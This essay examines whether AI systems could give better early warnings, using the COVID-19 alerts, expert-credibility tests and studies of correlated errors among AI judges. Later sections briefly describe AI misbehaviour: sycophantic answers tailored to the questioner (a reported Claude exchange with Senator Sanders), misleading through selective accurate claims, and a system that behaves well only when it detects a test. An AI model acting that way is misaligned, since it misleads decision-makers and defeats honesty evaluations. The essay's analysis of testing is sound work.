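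Associated Press' *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?* reports that on the evening of 30 December, Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in New York, received an email about a notice from Wuhan's health agency and had spent four hours on her report before HealthMap's alert went out. HealthMap rated its alert 3 out of 5 for seriousness, and its researchers took days to recognise its importance. The alert was a single line, according to the Pulitzer Center (2020). Pollack wrote a fuller report because the news reminded her of SARS, the coronavirus that had killed 774 people in 2003.

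A later comparison, *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020), reverses the order, dating ProMED's report to 30 December and HealthMap's first relevant news item to 31 December. The two alerts went out so close to midnight that the reversal could come from differences in how databases record dates. HealthMap's lead, if it had one, was at most about half an hour.

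BlueDot says that it warned its clients five days before the WHO, but this compares BlueDot's private warning with the WHO's public one. The WHO learned of the outbreak without BlueDot. On 31 December, its China office found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and its staff saw a report on ProMED, according to Medical Xpress' *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021).

No system that read the news could have given much more notice of COVID-19, because even a better algorithm can't read what officials prevent people from publishing. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* searched for reports of pneumonia and found 11 between October and December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018. Only two potentially relevant reports appeared before 31 December, and one seems to have been withdrawn. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan,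 warned his former classmates on 30 December, and the local authorities summoned him for questioning within hours.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate humans from machines. The Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021) notes that HealthMap helps run ProMED's website and that ProMED's editors can see the output of both automated systems. BlueDot's staff review what its software finds before the company warns anyone, according to CTV News' *How a Canadian company spotted the coronavirus outbreak before health officials*.

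### What people did with the alerts

At least one recipient acted quickly. BlueDot's clients included airlines, health officials in 12 countries, and hospitals such as Humber River Hospital in Toronto. Michael Gardam, an infectious disease doctor there, told CBS that the warning let him alert his colleagues and get them thinking about supplies. By the time everybody knew about the virus, protective equipment was very hard to buy. The precautions were cheap, and his hospital could take them itself. Toronto had also been through SARS, which killed 44 people in Canada.

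Governments were slower. The WHO said on 21 January 2020 that there was evidence of the virus passing between people, and on 30 January it declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time. An independent panel appointed by the WHO later said it thought the declaration should have come on 22 January (Medical Brief), but it was harsher about the weeks afterwards. It asked why the declaration "did not spur more action" and called February 2020 "a lost month", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. It also said that "Global political leadership was absent", as quoted by WUSF (2021).

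HealthMap's half-hour lead was very small compared with the two months between the first alerts and the end of February. By February, every government had heard the warning from the World Health Organization, the body responsible for giving it, so the warning no longer depended on an obscure website or a company's client list.

That does not prove that governments believed it. President Trump was still assuring Americans in March that everything was under control, and a leader might say that because he doubts the danger, wants to avoid panic or fears the cost of precautions. The panel's report doesn't show which reason applied. The panel did praise several countries in Asia and the Pacific for acting early. They had received the same declaration as everyone else, so their response must have depended on something about the countries themselves. Experience of earlier outbreaks is a plausible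 explanation, since Pollack and BlueDot's founder, Kamran Khan, both said that SARS made them take the first reports seriously.

The 2019 alerts are also an imperfect guide to what an AI system could do now. HealthMap's alert was one line with a middling score and no argument. A current language model could have written something like Pollack's report, explained the resemblance to SARS and answered a minister's questions about it. BlueDot had no clients in the United States, so a system with wider reach would also have gotten the early warning to more officials. These advantages matter in the first days of an outbreak, but they would have mattered less in February 2020, when human experts were already supplying the explanation.

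### Whether AI could change the later steps

The best case for AI is that it would do more than deliver the warning. Officials fail to act for different reasons, but a scientific report gives them all the same text. An AI system could ask a minister what is holding her back and respond to that. If she feels overwhelmed, it could suggest a first step, and if she worries about the budget, it could price several options overnight. The stronger intentions found by Remshard and colleagues and the donations in Czarnek and colleagues' study suggest that this kind of help can get people to do more than agree. But neither study included officials or required anything like the sacrifice that a pandemic plan does.

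Pricing more options could change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a minister puts the chance of a disaster at 30%, and her staff have shown her only one plan. It costs 70 million and would prevent 100 million in losses if the disaster happened. She should turn it down, because the expected saving is only 30 million. If an AI system finds a smaller plan that costs 20 million and would prevent 80 million of those losses, the expected saving is 24 million and she should accept. Human analysts could find the same plan, but a ministry with few analysts might never ask them to look.

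The opposing case is that many people who fail to act on a warning have understood it. Suppose three-quarters of the 80 million would otherwise fall on other countries. The smaller plan would then cost the minister's own country 20 million and save it an average of 6 million, and a clearer explanation would only make this more obvious to her. Climate change has this problem on a much larger scale, since each country pays for its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with everyone. A company that would lose money under a carbon tax doesn't need the science explained again, and it can ask its own AI system to work out how much it would save by waiting.

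Warnings are also harder to act on when the benefits come late. A minister pays for precautions this year, but the disaster may come under her successor, who will get the credit if the hospitals cope. An AI system could help by designing an agreement in which countries share the costs, or a plan whose benefits arrive before the next election. But other governments would still have to sign the agreement, and somebody would have to pay for the plan.

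## Deciding who should deliver the warning and what should back it

Where disbelief is the obstacle, an AI system's honesty adds no weight to its warning if the audience can't check it. Suppose half of the AI systems available to the health minister are honest, and warn in 80% of cases when a danger is real and in 10% when it is not. The other half are alarmist and warn in 80% of cases either way. A warning should raise her estimate that the danger is real from 10% to 47% if she knows the system is honest, and leave it at 10% if she knows it is alarmist. Because she can't tell which kind she has, she should raise her estimate only to about 16%, whichever kind gave the warning.

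Honesty is also hard to check directly, because an honest speaker says what it believes, and nobody can easily see what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. To address this, *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes holding systems to a rule against "negligent falsehoods", which is easier to assess than a rule against lying, and setting up institutions to evaluate systems before and after release. A system could pass such an evaluation and still be wrong about a new virus, but the minister would not have to rely only on the company's word.

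### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by independent experts, the experts' interests, and their track records. He wrote about people, but the minister can use the same kinds of evidence to judge an AI system.

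Arguments help least when the layperson can't judge the premises. Goldman suggests watching the debate instead. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. He adds that quick, smooth answers may also be a weak sign of knowledge, since a good debater can give them without knowing the subject. This sign is worthless for an AI system, because chatbots can argue as quickly and smoothly for false claims as for true ones. The minister should give weight only to the parts of an argument that she or her staff can check, such as the number of patients now in intensive care.

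The public usually learns how independent experts rate someone through degrees, licences and professional reviews. An AI system has no medical licence, and a high exam score shows only that it can answer exam questions. The ministry could get an independent appraisal by paying epidemiologists to examine how the system had reached its earlier warnings, but that appraisal would go out of date when the company replaced the model. Goldman argues that proven experts pass on their methods to the people they train, so a new graduate starts with some credibility. A model's reputation is weaker evidence about its next version, because the developer may have trained that version differently.

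To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Outsiders can usually rule out such a conflict of interest when an AI system warns about a virus, but not when it warns about AI, because they don't know whether its maker expects to gain or lose. Goldman is more worried about a bias shared by a whole field, since a layperson's second opinion will then have the same bias.

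He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can say today whether people in Santa Fe will see an eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A layperson can therefore verify an expert's skill afterwards without having it. AI systems can pass this test on short-range forecasts, but not yet on rare catastrophes. Even for short-range forecasts, the minister needs someone to tell her how hard the questions were, because a score of 80% means little without that.

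Agreement from others is the test that AI systems seem to pass most easily, since a minister can consult ten of them in a minute. Goldman's example of a guru with devoted followers shows why such agreement may be weak evidence. If the followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. A second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree when the first speaker is right than when the first speaker is wrong.

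A warning from the system described earlier has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it should move the minister from 20% to 60%. If a second, equally good system also warns her and makes its errors independently, the ratios multiply to 36 and she should go to 90%. If the second system only repeats the first, she should stay at 60%. She should also stay there if it repeats 80% of the first system's warnings, as long as it repeats true and false ones equally often.

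### Why ten AI systems are not ten witnesses

Real AI systems fall somewhere between those cases, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of where. If n judgements are equally correlated with one another, they are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the systems' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Ten systems with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent systems. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25 here. If the minister treated the ten systems as independent, each with a ratio of 6, she would multiply her odds by about 60 million. Raising 6 to the power of 1.2 instead is a rule of thumb, but it gets much closer to the truth, with a ratio of about 9 and an estimate of 69%.

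In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation among nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right.

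Other researchers have found similar losses on different tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models choose the better of two AI answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasts of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The last figure in the table comes from applying the formula to Spiro's correlation.

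| Task | AI judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relating two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Choosing the better answer | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Checking product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Forecasting is the task most like a warning and has the highest correlation, but that figure is probably too high. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so all three models' errors contain the same outcome. Even two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. At 0.2, ten people would count as about 3.6 independent forecasters, so a panel of human experts is also worth much less than the same number of independent opinions.

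According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula applies directly to the average of the raw errors only if every judge's errors vary by the same amount. But a simple vote count shows the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the 90.5% that the best model got alone. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

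Buying models from different companies helps a little. In the product-label study, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Better models may make the problem worse, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors. Spiro suggests that overlapping training text and similar training methods and designs could all be responsible.

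Groups of models can still be useful. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes earlier work in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, although the work used 31 questions, too few to reveal a modest difference. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that other models could replace them.

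The minister should therefore look for systems that differ, even if one is slightly less accurate. She can also give them different evidence, which stops systems from herding, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). One could receive only data on hospital admissions, another only data from sewage samples and a third only data on infections among travellers. If all three warned of the same outbreak, a fault in one set of data couldn't explain their agreement, though a shared mistake in reasoning still could.

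### Choosing the messenger

The AI system could deliver the warning alone, which is the fastest choice. This suits people who are willing to talk to the system, since AI has been most persuasive in conversation, and people who distrust the available experts. With the general public, though, a written warning from an AI system initially carries slightly less weight than one from a recognised expert.

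The system should probably leave the decision to people. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. The share who wanted none of them was 12% when the adviser would only give advice, compared with 38% when it would act for them. When choosing whom to consult, people most often picked an adviser that shared their values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. So an unwelcome recommendation need not put people off if it appeals to what they care about. These choices were hypothetical and concerned matters such as promotions and birthday parties, and people may be less receptive to a warning that costs money to heed.

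An expert could also give the warning without mentioning the AI system. At first, the public would take it as seriously as any expert's warning. But if she had only repeated the system's finding, she would be like the guru's follower, and her name would make the warning look better supported than it was. A journalist who discovered this could discredit both her and the finding. An expert alone is the right choice when she has reached the conclusion from her own evidence.

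The third possibility is for an expert to check the system's finding, present it openly as the system's and vouch for it. Some members of the public seem to want this. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) quotes respondents who thought that only people qualified to judge an AI system's output should use it. The expert's endorsement is informative because she could have refused to give it and will be blamed if the warning is wrong. Her checking matters more than her name, since in the disease-cluster example checking removed most of the false alarms but added some misses, while her name alone would persuade a citizen only slightly more than the AI system's would.

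*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the checking should happen before the warning goes out. In the experiment, 157 people played a student planning courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Either the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, at the adviser's request or automatically. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

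The mistake still damaged trust in the adviser. Without AI, it lowered average trust from 85 to 64 out of 100. When the adviser had asked the AI to check, trust was 83 without a mistake and 67 with one. People who saw the AI catch a mistake trusted it no more than people who saw it find nothing wrong. It also made no significant difference whether the AI stepped in automatically or on request.

Kim and colleagues infer that people held the human adviser responsible for the result, though they did not measure responsibility directly. Only 109 participants saw the AI, and it was never wrong, so those participants had little basis for judging it. The experiment also did not test an expert who presents an AI system's finding. Still, if an AI system publicly corrects an epidemiologist's warning, people may trust her less without trusting the system more, and may end up believing neither. A ministry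 can avoid this by having the system check her draft, and can keep a record of the corrections so that nobody can accuse it of hiding them.

Asking several AI systems separately is more useful for checking a warning than for delivering it. "Ten AI systems agree" sounds like strong evidence to people who don't know that these systems tend to make the same mistakes. Disagreement is more useful because it is less expected from such systems, and the expert can find out what they disagree about.

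For most warnings, the best messenger is an expert who has checked the finding and vouches for it, with the AI system available to answer questions afterwards. The ministry should choose a different messenger if the audience distrusts the expert's institution or if nobody can check the finding in time. Checking can be quick, as in 2019, when it took BlueDot's staff no more than two hours. When the warning is about AI, the expert should have no financial stake in an AI company.

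### Backing that a false warning could not get

The backing for a warning should be hard to get when the warning is false. If an official used a friendlier voice or a government logo to make people trust AI warnings more in general, trust in false warnings would rise as much as trust in true ones. The minister in the opening example would move to 47% after a warning from either the honest system or the alarmist one, though she should do so only for the honest one.

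Published calibration scores, which measure how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, meet this standard if an outsider keeps them. Spiro found that the three models, all now old, overestimated the chance of a "yes" answer by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. In warnings, "yes" often means that the harm will come, so this would be a bias towards alarm. A listener who knows about the bias can correct for it. If events that a system puts at 60% have happened 48% of the time, she can read its 60% as 48%.

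Spiro's scores also show how easily such a record can mislead. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the human crowd on Metaculus scored 0.084. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. But the questions were old, and on 27% of them all three models were so confidently right that they had probably seen the outcome in training. Without those questions, their scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, only a little better than always saying 50%. The comparison may be unfair to the models, because some of the removed questions were probably just easy and the models worked only from each question's title and background. A trustworthy record needs forecasts that its keeper dates before the event and can't delete later.

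A warning is also more credible if the system gives the same answer to people with different views, which Claude did not do when Senator Sanders pressed it about data centres. The ministry could extend the earlier test for sycophancy to 20 people, half of them posing as worried and half as sceptical. If the estimates run from 55% to 62%, the system is probably not just agreeing with the questioner, though its estimates could still be wrong. If the sceptics hear 20% and the worried hear 80%, the minister should ignore both figures. Each person should ask several times, because answers also vary by chance, but the repeated answers don't count as independent evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also applies the formula for correlated judges to repeated judgements.

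The best backing for a warning is evidence that others can verify, because they can then judge the warning without trusting the system. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict, and they overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether the system was right or wrong. People who trusted the system less tended to rely more on the documents, so evidence may reach listeners who are put off by an AI label.

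The documents in that experiment were one click away in the same window. In earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and people followed a link only 22% to 28% of the time. A warning should therefore contain its main evidence, such as the admission figures and their source. The ministry should also release the full data, so that others can see what the warning leaves out. The minister needn't read all of it, as long as a sceptical scientist could and she would hear about any serious objection.

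Training and testing for honesty are harder to use as backing. Outsiders can't see most of a company's training, so they depend on tests, and a test's value depends on how well it catches dishonest systems. If 95% of honest systems pass a test but only 20% of alarmist systems do, a warning from a system that passed should raise the minister's estimate from 10% to 29%. If 80% of alarmist systems pass, the warning should raise her estimate to only about 17%, barely above the 16% she would reach with no test. The test would be useless if a system behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

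Accuracy is also a weaker standard than honesty, since a chatbot can mislead by choosing accurate claims selectively. An honesty test for warnings should therefore check what a system leaves out. Testers could give it a file containing strong evidence against the danger and see whether it includes that evidence in its warning.

### An experiment that would settle more of the question

None of these experiments varied the source, the topic and the sender's interest together and then asked people to give something up. A university or a large ministry could do this with eight versions of one warning. Half the participants would read that it came from an AI system and half that it came from a named expert. Half would read about hospitals losing control of their AI systems and half about a virus. Half would also read that the AI system's maker or the expert's employer stood to profit from the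 recommended precautions. To keep the source labels truthful, the AI system could write the text and the expert could check and endorse it.

Participants would estimate the danger before and after reading the warning, so that the researchers can calculate the weight of advice. They would then decide how much of a £5 bonus to donate to an organisation that prepares for that danger. People may like one organisation more than the other, so the researchers should compare responses to the AI system's and the expert's warnings within each topic.

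The experiment would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. For a yes-or-no choice that half the participants would make, that is a difference of about five percentage points. Kim and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect equivalent to about 0.5 standard deviations between two groups, which takes about one twenty-fifth as many people, so it could easily have missed a difference this small.

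Each comparison can pool participants across the eight versions. With 3,140 people, or about 390 per version, half would see each source, which is enough to compare the AI system with the expert overall. Testing whether people discount AI systems more heavily when the topic is AI requires more participants, because it compares two differences. A sample of 3,140 could detect this effect only if the AI system's disadvantage were at least 0.2 standard deviations larger for the AI topic than for the virus. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 12,600 people.

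The results could change who delivers the warning. If the AI system did worse only when participants knew its maker stood to profit, a ministry could use a system whose maker had no stake. If it did worse only on the AI topic, an independent expert should give warnings about AI, but the system could still warn about viruses. And if people believed the expert more but gave the same amount after either warning, the ministry would do better to work on making the precautions cheaper.
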